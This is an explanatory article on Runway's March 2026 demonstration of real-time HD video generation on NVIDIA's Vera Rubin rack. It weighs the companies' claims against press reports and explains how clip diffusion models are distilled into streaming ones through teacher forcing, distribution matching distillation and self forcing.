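# Runway's March 2026 demonstration of real-time HD video generation

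## Background: AI video, Runway's models and NVIDIA's hardware

Runway is a New York company that develops AI models for making and editing video. In March 2026, at the chipmaker NVIDIA's GTC conference, Runway showed a model that produced high-definition video while the user was prompting it, with the first frame appearing in under 100 milliseconds. News had come on 5 January that an existing Runway model, Gen-4.5, had taken one day to move onto NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin hardware. Press reports often merge the two events, which are easy to confuse because they involve the same companies and hardware, and because people mean several different things when they call a video model fast.

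### The company

Runway released its first public video model, Gen-1, in 2023. Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, now describes three lines of business: an online studio for generating and editing video, images and audio, which the company says has more than 60 million users; a programming interface for developers; and simulation tools for robotics. Runway also resells competitors' models. The autumn 2026 entries in its *Product Updates & Changelog* include Seedance from ByteDance, Kling from Kuaishou and Gemini Omni from Google, so a clip made in Runway may not come from a Runway model.

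Runway's ambitions have shifted towards what it calls world models, systems that simulate how an environment changes when someone acts in it. Co-founder and co-CEO Anastasis Germanidis described this strategy, which targets robotics and video games, in JDN's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026), an interview that followed the opening of a research hub in Paris. Annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by September 2026, with over $40 million of that added in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*.

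### How a text-to-video model works

A text-to-video model takes a written description, called a prompt, and generates a short video that matches it. An image-to-video model also takes a still picture and animates it. Most leading systems, including Gen-4.5, are diffusion models, which make a picture or video by removing noise in repeated steps.

The first problem is the amount of data. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contain 240 frames and about 221 million pixels, each with three colour values. Developers therefore train a compressor that turns video into a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder that reverses the process. The compressed units are called latent frames, and the decoder turns each one into one or more visible frames. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment*, a survey of the field by the investment firm Activant Capital, explains that most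 leading models compress height, width and time together. A weak compressor causes blur, flicker or jerky motion that later stages cannot repair.

The second part is the network that removes noise. During training, developers add a known amount of random noise to compressed real clips and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise they added. The clips have written descriptions attached, so the network also learns which words go with which images and movements.

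To generate a clip, the system starts with an array of pure noise the size of the whole compressed clip. In each denoising pass, the network estimates the noise, guided by the prompt, and the system subtracts part of it. The system repeats this step, often dozens of times, and large shapes and movements settle before fine detail. The decoder then turns the cleaned latent frames into pictures. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a noticeably different clip each time.

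In an ordinary video model, every pass works on every frame of the clip. This helps with consistency, since the network can fit the beginning of a movement to its end, but it also means that no frame is finished until the last pass. If a 240-frame clip needs 30 passes, all 240 frames still contain noise after the 29th, so the system can't show the opening second while it works on the rest. A faster chip shortens the wait, but the viewer still sees nothing until the whole clip is finished.

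Magnific resells Runway's Gen 4.5 model, and its documentation, *Runway Gen 4.5 integration*, describes how customers order a clip. The customer's software sends a request, receives a task number, and then either checks repeatedly whether the job is done or waits for a notification. A clip typically takes 30 to 90 seconds.

### Gen-4.5

Runway released Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025. According to Runway's help pages, it accepts text, or text with an image, and returns clips of 2 to 10 seconds at 24 or 25 frames a second, with a resolution of 720p in the standard widescreen format. At launch it ran on Hopper and Blackwell, the two generations of NVIDIA chips before Rubin.

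In its launch announcement, Runway (2025) described the model's photorealistic output as "indistinguishable from real-world footage" but acknowledged three weaknesses. Effects sometimes come before their causes, so that a door opens before anyone presses the handle. Objects vanish or appear without reason, such as a cup that disappears after something passes in front of it. Actions also succeed too often, so that a badly aimed kick still scores. Runway noted that these faults matter particularly for world models, which have to get the results of an action right. They also matter more in live use than in ordinary production, because an editor can discard a bad clip and run the prompt again, while viewers of a live stream have already seen the mistake.

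Much of the publicity for Gen-4.5 rested on its ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It entered the company's text-to-video board in first place with 1,247 Elo points. Voters on the site see two videos made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose one. The Elo score, a system borrowed from chess, measures how often people prefer one model's output to another's. The Decoder listed the runners-up on 30 November 2025 as Google's Veo 3 with 1,226 points, Kling 2.5 with 1,225 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro with 1,206. On the usual Elo scale, a 21-point lead means that voters would choose Gen-4.5 over Veo 3 in only about 53 of 100 comparisons. Gen-4.5's clips in these comparisons were silent, as Runway did not announce sound for the model until 11 December, in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), the launch page for its next family of models.

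Gen-4.5 did not keep its lead, and in a copy of the leaderboard that the AI company Reka published in spring 2026, it was eighth, behind models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Kuaishou, xAI and others. By the middle of the year, the top five in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranged from Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 at 1,357 points to a version of Kling 3.0 at 1,232, and did not include Gen-4.5. Its old score of 1,247 can't be compared with these, because Elo scores change as new models join the pool. Newer models have since challenged those leaders too. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was second among models without sound, which the same page also lists, but by mid-November 2026 it was sixth on a separate video leaderboard run by the site Arena, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The two leaderboards have different voters and entrants, so this is only a rough sign of how quickly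 models lose their rank.

Runway still called Gen-4.5 "the world's best video model" on its home page in autumn 2026, and announced no successor in its release notes from mid-September to 20 November. The model's first-place ranking is best read as applying to one week in late 2025. Voters judged the picture quality of finished clips, so the ranking doesn't measure speed.

### GWM-1

Ten days after Gen-4.5, Runway announced GWM-1, a second family of models built on Gen-4.5. Runway described it as a "general world model" that generates video frame by frame, runs in real time and responds to camera movements, robot commands or sound. Runway trained three variants separately from the same base. GWM Worlds extends a still scene into a space that the user can move through. GWM Avatars, which Runway now sells as Runway Characters, produces a talking character whose face and lips move in time with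 speech. GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's cameras would record if the robot made a given movement, so engineers can test control software without risking a robot.

Unlike Gen-4.5, GWM-1 makes each frame from past frames and the latest input, a method known as causal generation, so it can show one frame before making the next. According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, it produced up to two minutes of video at launch, at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second, but Runway had not disclosed the models' size, their training data or any performance measurements. Without measurements, the claim that the models ran in real time was hard to assess from outside, and it did not specify what hardware they needed.

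### The Vera Rubin NVL72

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers designed it to draw computer graphics, but it also suits neural networks, because running a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that directs the work and moves data. A rack is a tall cabinet that holds this equipment in a data centre, with shared power, cooling and network connections.

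The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a single rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA connects the GPUs through its own high-speed links, NVLink, so closely that they can work as one accelerator, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes it. NVIDIA gives these figures on its product page:

| | One Rubin GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
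| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVFP4 inference (sparse) | 50 PFLOPS | 3,600 PFLOPS |
| NVFP4 training (dense) | 35 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS |
| 16-bit arithmetic (dense) | 4 PFLOPS | 288 PFLOPS |

One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second. Inference means running a finished model rather than training it. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format for storing a number in four bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so small groups of numbers share a scaling factor to recover some of the lost range. Such short numbers take less memory and less time to multiply, and many networks still work despite the rounding. "Sparse" means that the figure applies when the chip skips some multiplications by zero. With ordinary 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the same rack reaches 288 PFLOPS, less than a twelfth of the 3,600. How much of the 3,600 a video model could use depends on how well it works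 with four-bit numbers.

In its best-known comparison, NVIDIA says the rack cuts the cost of running a language model to a tenth of Blackwell's. The company calculated the cost per million tokens, the word fragments such models read and write, for a model named Kimi-K2-Thinking. The ratio should not be assumed to hold for video without a test.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the Rubin platform was in full production, but the rack was not due until the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Ordinary customers could not yet buy the machine when Runway gave its demonstration in March.

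### Four measures of speed

Four quantities turn up in reports about fast video, often under the one word "latency" or "real-time".

Time to first frame is the delay between a request and the first visible frame. Frame rate is the number of frames shown per second. At 24 frames a second, a model that generates video live has about 41.7 milliseconds to produce each frame. Response delay is the time between a new instruction given during a stream and the first frame that reflects it. Total clip time is how long the user waits for a complete clip.

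Suppose three systems each have to deliver ten seconds of video, or 240 frames. System A is an ordinary clip model that needs a minute. System B streams at full speed and keeps half a second of finished frames in reserve, in case of a hitch. System C also streams, but can make only eight frames a second and shows each as soon as it is ready. Ignoring the time that data spends on the network, the figures come out like this:

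| | Time to first frame | Frame rate | Response delay | All 240 frames delivered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 24 fps, once finished | no running stream | 60 s |
| B | 0.1 s | 24 fps | about 0.5 s | about 10 s |
| C | 0.1 s | 8 fps | up to 0.25 s | about 30 s |

A video model generates in real time if it produces frames at least as fast as they play. Two systems could both show a first frame within 100 milliseconds, yet only one might keep up with playback. The other would stutter, even if it reacted sooner to a new instruction. Runway's demonstration had a time to first frame of under 100 milliseconds, which is not enough by itself to tell which kind of system it was.

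Published figures for ordinary clip models are nearly all total times to generate a clip. The Artificial Analysis averages in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* range from 39.1 seconds for Vidu Q2 to 448.4 seconds for Sora 2 Pro, but they are hard to compare because no clip length is given. For a live system, the time per frame and the delay before a reply are more useful. On its *Research Papers* page, Runway's summary of its July 2026 paper on Runway Characters reports 37 milliseconds of model time per frame at 24 frames a second, which leaves under five milliseconds to spare in each frame. Runway rightly treats the time from the end of the user's speech to the character's reply as a separate quantity.

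### What "HD" means

The same summary describes the characters as running in "HD resolution", which can mean either 720p (1280 by 720 pixels) or 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels, which sellers often label "Full HD"). The larger picture has 2.25 times as many pixels, and a model has to produce them in the same 41.7 milliseconds. Gen-4.5 works at 720p, and so does GWM Worlds 2, the interactive model Runway presented in September 2026.

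Viewers may care less than engineers do about the difference between 720p and 1080p. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for video with sound, the 1080p "Pro" version of Kling 3.0 scored 1,093 points and the 720p "Standard" version scored 1,087, each with a margin of error of about nine points. But the difference is large for a claim about speed, because 1080p has 2.25 times as many pixels as 720p, and "HD" can mean either.

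## The January port and the March demonstration: what was shown and what was said

Runway presented its work on NVIDIA's new hardware three times in early 2026. On 5 January it announced that it had moved Gen-4.5 onto the Vera Rubin NVL72 in one day. At GTC in San Jose (16–19 March), it showed a new model that streamed video in response to prompts. On 31 March it discussed the work again at its own AI Summit in New York. Almost everything known about these events comes from the two companies, directly or through writers who relied on them.

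### The one-day port

Runway (2026) announced the port in the same week that NVIDIA presented the Rubin platform at the CES trade show. Runway said that Gen-4.5 had moved from Hopper chips to the NVL72 "within a single day" and was the first video model to run on the new hardware. Richard Kerris, who runs NVIDIA's media and entertainment business, said the quick move showed that the platform was ready for creative work and robotics.

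A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and software that directs the GPUs' calculations. The weights and much of the software don't depend on a particular chip, because developers usually write the software for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which has carried over from one generation of GPUs to the next since 2006. To port a model, engineers install the new system's libraries, load the weights, rebuild any routines written specifically for the old chip, spread the work over the new GPUs and check that the model still generates clips correctly. Runway did not say how much of this it had to do, but it can't have rewritten much if the whole job took a day.

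The January port is useful news for a studio or cloud company that has a model working on older chips and wants to know that moving to a new rack won't take months of adaptation. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because Runway had made a similar move before. Gen-4.5 already ran on Blackwell, the generation between Hopper and Rubin.

The port is not evidence of real-time speed, and Runway gave no speed for Gen-4.5 on the new rack. Its announcement used the words "real time" for GWM-1 and for the Rubin platform, which it said "accelerates real-time, long-form, high-fidelity video generation". TestingCatalog's *Runway launches Gen-4.5 and GWM-1 models on NVIDIA Rubin* described Gen-4.5 itself as "designed for real-time, high-fidelity video generation", which Runway had not said.

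Runway also cited the 50 PFLOPS of inference that NVIDIA advertises for each Rubin GPU. That figure is for calculations with four-bit numbers, and Runway did not say whether it had converted Gen-4.5 to that format.

Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's other co-CEO, went a little further in an interview. In *Cris Valenzuela*, the journalist Jon Fortt reports that early tests after the port showed meaningful gains in speed, and that Runway could make longer and more coherent videos with less hardware. Fortt's text, an AI-assisted summary of the interview, has no numbers and doesn't name the chip Runway used for comparison. If that chip was Hopper, almost any demanding program would have run faster on hardware two generations newer. The remarks are believable, but they would also be true if a clip took 20 seconds to generate instead of 60, and a viewer would still have to wait for it to finish.

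In the January announcement, Valenzuela's quotation is about GWM-1, whose "long-context, physics-aware workloads" he described as a good match for Rubin. A long-context workload requires the model to keep a lot of earlier material in memory. A world model must do this for a room to look the same when the user turns back to it. So even in January, Runway associated live generation with GWM-1 and the port with Gen-4.5.

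### The preview at GTC

The week of the conference, RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) described the March event as a research preview that Runway had developed with NVIDIA. It reported that a new real-time model running on Vera Rubin hardware generated HD video with a time to first frame under 100 milliseconds. A research preview shows unfinished work, and Runway gave no launch date.

*Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms*, an article on aiproductivity.ai, is the only source that gives a specific date for the demonstration, 18 March, the third day of the conference. RCTV's roundup of 20 March is consistent with that date, but no stronger evidence confirms it. The media and entertainment entries in NVIDIA's live coverage of the conference (NVIDIA, 2026) describe translation tools, video sharpening and a sports partnership with Lenovo, but do not mention Runway.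 The preview was apparently a minor item at an event with about 1,000 sessions.

The best record of what viewers saw is a pair of pictures credited to Runway in PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time*. One is a grid of fifteen images of a generated woman in a black top, touching her hair and looking in different directions. The other shows a woman stretching one arm up and the other to the side, surrounded by an editing interface that includes the prompt describing her movement. According to PetaPixel, the woman acted out prompts within milliseconds of someone entering them.

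New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* adds that the video began from a still image. The user would therefore have supplied a picture of a person, typed an instruction and watched the person carry it out. New Atlas called it the first AI video tool that "genuinely seems to start streaming instantly in high-definition". GWM-1 had already generated 720p video live in December, so what was new was mostly the very short wait and the typed instructions.

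PetaPixel also repeated two technical points from the website Interesting Engineering. The first was that the model streamed frames continuously, more like a game engine than an ordinary video generator. A game engine draws each frame just before the player sees it, so it can respond to what the player has just done. The second was that the technology still had trouble keeping a character consistent, because the picture tends to drift from its source as the model goes on generating. Pictures of a woman posing can't show how serious that problem was, or how the model would handle a crowd, a fight or a moving camera.

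These reports are only partly independent of one another. New Atlas credits Runway as its source. PetaPixel took its pictures from Runway and much of its explanation from Interesting Engineering. Schonauer (2026), a short April item in *State of the Art*, also uses Interesting Engineering as its source. All of them give the 100-millisecond figure, but none reports that anyone outside the two companies timed the model.

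RCTV also quoted Valenzuela on "a major leap in performance", but he was talking about Rubin CPX, a separate NVIDIA chip for very long inputs and video generation. RCTV notes that CPX was missing from Huang's keynote slides. The March model ran on different hardware, so the remark is not evidence about that model.

### The summit in New York

Less than two weeks later, Runway held its first AI Summit. The architecture firm KPF, which had a speaker there, dates the event to 31 March in *Andy Christoforou Featured as Panelist at Runway AI Summit 2026*. Kerris gave a talk on computing infrastructure and creativity, which Runway lists at 23 minutes.

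Runway later published a write-up of the talk, *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface*. Kerris recalled that Runway had brought its "4.5 software up in a day on Vera Rubin" and that the results "blew us all away". He then called this another milestone for real-time graphics "with real-time generative AI". A listener could easily have concluded that Gen-4.5 had become a real-time model on the day of the port.

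Runway's text around the quotations is more careful. Runway wrote that three months earlier Gen-4.5 had needed minutes to generate a scene, whereas "the new model" on Vera Rubin did so instantly. A director could give another instruction and see new frames appear. Runway did not name the new model or give a frame rate.

In a newsletter, jerrodlew wrote that the user in the summit demonstration could start a video and then keep trying new reactions and changes with live prompts, producing several options from a single process. The writer thought this would let people work quickly and "upscale at the end", using software to enlarge and sharpen the version they chose. If Runway intended the same workflow, the live picture could have been rougher than the final one, but upscaling may be only the writer's idea.

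The newsletter also states that Gen-4.5 now generates video in under 100 milliseconds, but later calls the demonstration "an indication" of something still to come. Its writer was clearly impressed and offers readers a discount code for Runway. The newsletter is useful for its description of what happened on screen, but it is weak evidence about which model was running.

### Which model ran

The sources disagree about which model Runway demonstrated. jerrodlew identifies it as Gen-4.5. RCTV describes a new model, but adds that the preview revealed Gen-4.5 running on Vera Rubin "ahead of its public release". That can't be right, because Runway had released Gen-4.5 on 1 December and announced the port on 5 January. New Atlas and PetaPixel call the model "as-yet-unnamed", and the aiproductivity.ai article also reports that Runway had not named it.

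Runway's later statements are strong evidence that the March demonstration did not use the standard Gen-4.5. In May, Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) gave Gen-4.5 as its example of a tool that makes a complete output all at once, and contrasted it with GWM-1. Runway would have had little reason to draw that contrast if the standard Gen-4.5 had been streaming live two months earlier.

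Faster hardware alone is also unlikely to explain the demonstration's speed. To show a first frame in a tenth of a second, Gen-4.5 would have to complete the entire clip in that time, which is 300 to 900 times faster than the usual 30 to 90 seconds. The advertised peak of a Rubin GPU is only about 25 times that of an H100, a Hopper chip, and even this comparison favors Rubin because it uses four-bit arithmetic for Rubin and eight-bit for the H100. Runway could have gained more speed by spreading one clip over many GPUs, and some of the usual wait may be time in a queue, so the calculation is not conclusive. But faster hardware would not explain how the woman could respond to a new prompt in the middle of a stream.

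The most useful clue came six months after GTC, in Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), published on 10 September. The company explained that it makes real-time models by post-training its base models, "such as Gen-4.5". Post-training here means training a finished model further so that it generates frames in order and in far fewer denoising passes. The resulting model starts from a first frame and a caption, which matches New Atlas' account of a still image that comes to life.

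The March model was probably a fast descendant of Gen-4.5, which would explain why some people called it Gen-4.5 and others called it new. This is an inference, because Runway did not mention the GTC demonstration in its September article, and "such as" allows for a different base model, including one that Runway had not released.

GWM-1 is another candidate. gen-ai.news' *Runway wants to turn AI video generation into a live stream* (2026) names it as the technical foundation of Runway's streaming work. The demonstrated model could still descend from Gen-4.5, because *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* reported that the GWM-1 models are post-trained versions of Gen-4.5. The controls fit less well. The woman in the demonstration followed written directions, which Runway did not include in its May list of ways to steer GWM-1 live.

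In September, GWM Worlds 2 added live text control, letting users steer with free-form text as well as camera movements. Runway built it in the same general way, by turning a slow model that worked on whole clips into one that could generate frames in order. The March model may have been an early relative of GWM Worlds 2, but the only evidence is their resemblance.

### What the companies did not disclose

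The accounts of the March demonstration leave out most of the facts an engineer would need to judge it. Runway has since published such facts about Runway Characters, its talking avatars, in a technical paper released in November. 凤凰网科技's *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026) summarised that paper. The comparison below draws on that article and on Runway's July summary.

| | March demonstration | Runway Characters |
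|---|---|---|
| Resolution | "HD" | 704 × 1088 pixels |
| Frame rate | not stated | 24 fps |
| GPUs for one stream | not stated | four H100s, down from eight |
| Length of stream | not stated | must keep pace for a whole conversation |
| Delay | under 100 ms to first frame | time per frame and time to reply, given separately |
| Size of model | not stated | about 57 billion parameters |

A parameter is an adjustable number in a network, so the last row roughly indicates how much calculation each frame requires.

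Runway does not use "HD" only for 720p or 1080p. It described Characters as running in HD, but its frames of 704 by 1088 pixels contain about 766,000 pixels, 17 per cent fewer than 720p. The March picture could have been that size, or nearly three times as large if it was 1080p.

The 100 milliseconds alone doesn't determine the frame rate, which also depends on how many frames the model generates at once. Characters generates them in groups of four. If the March model did the same and took 100 milliseconds for every group, it would have produced 40 frames a second, well above playback speed. If it generated single frames at that pace, it would have produced only 10 a second, and the video would have stuttered. Only the word "real-time" in the announcement implies that the model kept up with playback.

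New Atlas listed the specifications of the full rack, but no source says that the demonstration used all 72 GPUs. Characters later ran on four H100s, which are two generations older, so a live stream doesn't necessarily need a whole rack. A single NVL72 could serve 72 people at once if the March model needed one GPU, but only one person if it needed all 72.

The length of the stream matters because ten good seconds would be enough for an impressive demonstration but not for a game or a live broadcast. The drift that Interesting Engineering mentioned also tends to get worse over time. GWM-1's two-minute limit at launch may not apply to a different model.

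New Atlas describes the 100 milliseconds as the time from prompt to first frame. In that time, the system has to process the text and the starting image, generate the first frames, decode them into visible pictures and send them to a screen. A company can start timing at the first of these steps or at a later one. If the user was far from the rack, the network alone could have added tens of milliseconds. It is also unclear whether 100 milliseconds was a typical result or the best one, and whether the system had prepared the still image before the user typed anything.

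The figure may also cover only the start of a stream. PetaPixel's description of the woman reacting within milliseconds is about response delay, for which Runway gave no separate number. In the method Runway described in September, the user chooses the caption at the start. If the March system worked that way, each new prompt might have started a new stream from the last visible frame, and the response delay would have been about the same as the delay at the start. If it accepted new prompts during a stream, any frames waiting to be shown would have added to the response delay.

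### What each company had to gain

A live demonstration is decent evidence that a system can do something once, under conditions its makers chose. Runway picked the starting image and had access to hardware its customers did not. It could also rehearse prompts and leave out those that went badly. Outsiders would need to run repeated tests to find out how often the model failed, how many people could use it at once and what a minute of video cost.

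Runway had good reasons to want attention. It competes with Google and OpenAI, which have far more money, although TechCrunch reported that Runway had raised close to $860 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion. Gen-4.5 was losing its place at the top of the rankings for finished clips. Speed gave Runway another way to stand out and supported its plans for games and robotics, where a slow model is of little use.

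The demonstration appealed to NVIDIA because it gave customers a reason to buy Rubin that was unrelated to chatbots. Live video was a demanding use for the new rack, and people could understand it immediately. At GTC, Huang said he saw at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. Kerris made the sales argument openly at the summit, where he told business leaders to treat AI as "a new compute model" and rebuild their work around it.

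The aiproductivity.ai article argued that because Runway chose GTC over an event of its own, the demonstration was as much about selling NVIDIA's hardware as about Runway's products. The summit weakens that argument a little, since Runway showed real-time generation to its own customers within two weeks. But it still had no product to offer them, and Kerris was there to talk about Vera Rubin.

A real-time model on Rubin is plausible, since Runway later reported 24 frames a second for Characters on much older chips. But the claim that the model combined HD video with a first frame in under 100 milliseconds still comes only from two companies that both stood to benefit from it.

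## How a video model is made to generate as fast as it plays

Runway has not published how it built the model it showed in March, but its September article on instant generation describes how it makes real-time models in general. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a system that generates a clickable screen frame by frame. Runway built the system from Gen-4.5 in three stages: it made the model generate frames in order, cut its denoising passes to a few, and trained it on its own output.

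Most of the ideas come from open research. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned an ordinary video model into a streaming one called CausVid. Six months later, *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tackled CausVid's main weakness, that the picture got worse as the stream went on. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026), Runway's technical paper on its talking avatars, cites both.

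### Why a clip model keeps the viewer waiting

Most current video models use a transformer network, which divides the compressed clip into small pieces called tokens. For each token, an operation called attention calculates how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In a clip model, attention works in both directions in time, so a token from the first second can draw on tokens from the fifth. Researchers call this full or bidirectional attention.

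A clip model has to finish all its frames together because the first frame depends on the last. *AR-Edit* (2026), a paper on editing video live, says that the need for the entire sequence "precludes streaming" in Wan 2.1, a widely used open model. The computation required for attention also grows with the square of the number of frames, so a clip twice as long needs four times as much computation for attention.

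Live control adds a problem that faster chips can't solve. If a model needs the fifth second of a video to finish the first, it can't finish the first if the fifth depends on an instruction the user hasn't typed yet.

Yin and colleagues measured how long each model took to start showing a ten-second clip. Their original model took 219 seconds, and CausVid took 1.3 seconds on the same type of GPU.

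### Teacher forcing: making the model causal

The first stage removes the model's access to the future. Engineers add a mask to the attention operation that blocks every connection from a frame to a later one. The probability of a whole video then splits into a chain, in which each frame depends only on the frames before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

The model still uses diffusion, but it generates one frame at a time instead of the whole clip. In practice, it often generates a small group of frames, or chunk, at a time. CausVid lets each frame attend to every frame in its own chunk and in earlier chunks, but not to later chunks. This keeps some of the benefit of looking ahead but makes the wait slightly longer.

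A model that has always relied on future frames needs retraining to work without them, and Runway uses teacher forcing to do this. Engineers add noise to the latent frames of a real clip and train the network to clean each one, using the real, noise-free earlier frames as context. The "teacher" is the real footage, not another model. Because the whole clip already exists, the network can train on all its frames in parallel, which makes this stage efficient. A variant called diffusion forcing adds a different amount of noise to each frame, so the context is sometimes imperfect.

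Runway converted its entire architecture this way and concluded that a design made for full attention "adapts cleanly" to generating frames in order, but it gave no scores to support this. After this stage, the model can stream in principle but is still much too slow, because every latent frame needs dozens of passes.

### Distribution matching distillation: from fifty passes to four

Better sampling methods can cut the number of passes an image model needs to between 20 and 50, but quality drops sharply with fewer. The usual remedy is distillation, which trains a fast student model to reproduce the output of a slow teacher model.

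*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the student so that its pictures, taken together, are distributed like the teacher's. The more direct approach is to give both models the same starting noise and train the student to copy the teacher's exact result, but that is hard to learn and requires the teacher to run all its passes for every example. CausVid extended the distribution matching method from still images to video, replacing a 50-pass model with a 4-pass one.

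Write q for the distribution of the student's videos and p for the distribution the student should match. The objective is to make the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them as small as possible:

KL(q ‖ p) = E[ log q(x) − log p(x) ], where x is a video from the student

E means the average over many videos. The quantity is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the student makes videos that are unlikely under p.

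Nobody can calculate q(x) or p(x) directly for something as complicated as a video. Training only needs the gradient, though, which is the direction in which to adjust the student's weights θ. The gradient depends on the scores of the two distributions. A score is the direction in which a small change to a video would make it more probable, and a diffusion model provides an estimate of exactly that when it removes noise. The working formula is:

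∇θ KL ≈ E[ w(t) · ( s_critic(x_t, t) − s_teacher(x_t, t) ) · ∂x/∂θ ]

Here x_t is the student's video with noise added at level t, w(t) is a factor that balances the noise levels, and ∂x/∂θ describes how the video changes when the student's weights θ change.

Training uses three networks. The student is the fast generator and the only one that users will run. The teacher is the original model, kept frozen, and it supplies s_teacher. The critic starts as a copy of a pretrained model and keeps training on the student's latest videos, so that s_critic reflects what the student currently produces.

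In each round, the student generates a video, the engineers add noise to it, and the teacher and the critic each estimate how to clean it. Suppose the student tends to make skies too blue. The critic has trained on those skies, so its estimate keeps the extra blue, while the teacher's estimate shifts the skies towards a normal colour. The difference between the two estimates is used to adjust the student so that it makes skies less blue. When the student's videos are distributed like the teacher's, the two estimates agree and the adjustment falls to zero. Huang and colleagues update the critic five times for each update of the student, because an out-of-date critic would give the wrong difference.

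The added noise is necessary because early in training the student's videos may look so unlike real ones that the two distributions hardly overlap, which makes the scores useless. Noise spreads out both distributions until they overlap.

The method is known to reduce variety. The objective is averaged over the student's own videos, so it penalises implausible videos but barely penalises the student for never making some plausible kind of video. In 2023 Yin and colleagues countered this with an extra penalty based on stored examples of the teacher's output. CausVid used 1,000 such examples to start the student off, but its output was still less varied than the teacher's. Someone who tries one prompt after another to see different options, as users reportedly did at Runway's summit, might notice the reduced variety.

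The teacher can use full attention even though the student can't, because the method compares finished videos rather than the steps that led to them. In tests by CausVid's developers, a student trained with a full-attention teacher scored 64.4 for the quality of individual frames, compared with 61.7 for one trained with a causal teacher, and it also followed the text better. The causal teacher's errors built up over time, and its student inherited them. Runway also uses a frozen teacher with full attention.

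### Training on the model's own output

Runway runs this distillation twice, first "off-policy" and then "on-policy". The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the behaviour of the model being trained. In the off-policy round, the student generates each frame with real footage as its context. This saves memory and time, and Runway considers it a good start, but it differs from actual use, where the model has to continue from frames it generated itself.

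Those frames contain small mistakes. A slightly warm skin tone in one frame becomes context for the next, which may come out a little warmer still. Soon the model is working from frames unlike any in its training data, so its predictions become less reliable and the errors grow faster. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the generated frames exposure bias, and the resulting buildup of errors drift or error accumulation. Runway points out that a language model can correct itself partway through a text, whereas a video model keeps building on the flawed frame.

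Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, in *LongForcing* (2026), give a simple way to think about this. Let b be the chance that a stream has visibly degraded, a the chance that a good stream goes bad in the next short stretch, and r the chance that a bad one recovers. Then:

b(next) = (1 − b) · a + b · (1 − r)

With a made-up value of 2 per cent for a, and no recovery, 64 per cent of streams have degraded after 50 stretches, and eventually all of them will. With the same a and an r of 10 per cent, the share levels off at about 17 per cent. So a model for long streams has to be able to return to a good picture after an error, as well as avoid errors. It can't learn to recover by training on real footage alone, because that footage contains no such errors.

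In on-policy training, the student generates a whole sequence, using each new latent frame as context for the next, as it will in use. The teacher and critic then assess the complete sequence. Huang and colleagues introduced this method for video, calling it self forcing, and compared it with the alternatives on VBench, an automated test of picture quality and how well a video matches its prompt. All the models compared were built on the same small base model and generated five-second clips.

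| Training method | Passes | Score, three latent frames at a time | Score, one latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 50 | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion forcing | 50 | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Teacher forcing, then distillation | 4 | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Diffusion forcing, then distillation | 4 | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self forcing with distillation | 4 | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The last column is the harder test, because a model that generates one latent frame at a time builds on its own output three times as often. Self forcing lost almost nothing in that column, while every other method lost between two and six points. This is good evidence that training on the model's own output solves much of the problem over five seconds of video. It also fits Runway's remark that most of its gains came from the on-policy round, though Runway published no figures for that round.

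Huang and colleagues limited the computing resources needed to generate whole sequences during training by using the four-pass student from the beginning and letting only one randomly chosen pass per frame contribute to the adjustment. Training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on 64 H100 GPUs, but Runway Characters is much larger, with about 57 billion parameters.

They also stopped the training signal from flowing back through the stored history of earlier frames. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) points out that, with this shortcut, a bad frame late in the sequence can train the model to read its history better, but not to store a better history.

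Runway starts training the student on short practice sequences and lengthens them as the student improves, which it reports worked better than any fixed length. Long sequences are useful because a fault that first appears after 20 seconds can't show up in a five-second exercise. *LongForcing* also proves that a student can match its teacher perfectly on every short window and still go completely wrong over a long stream, since short windows don't determine how they fit together. But Runway found that starting with long sequences made training unstable. By the end of a long sequence, an untrained student has drifted so far that the teacher's correction refers to a video the student was never close to making.

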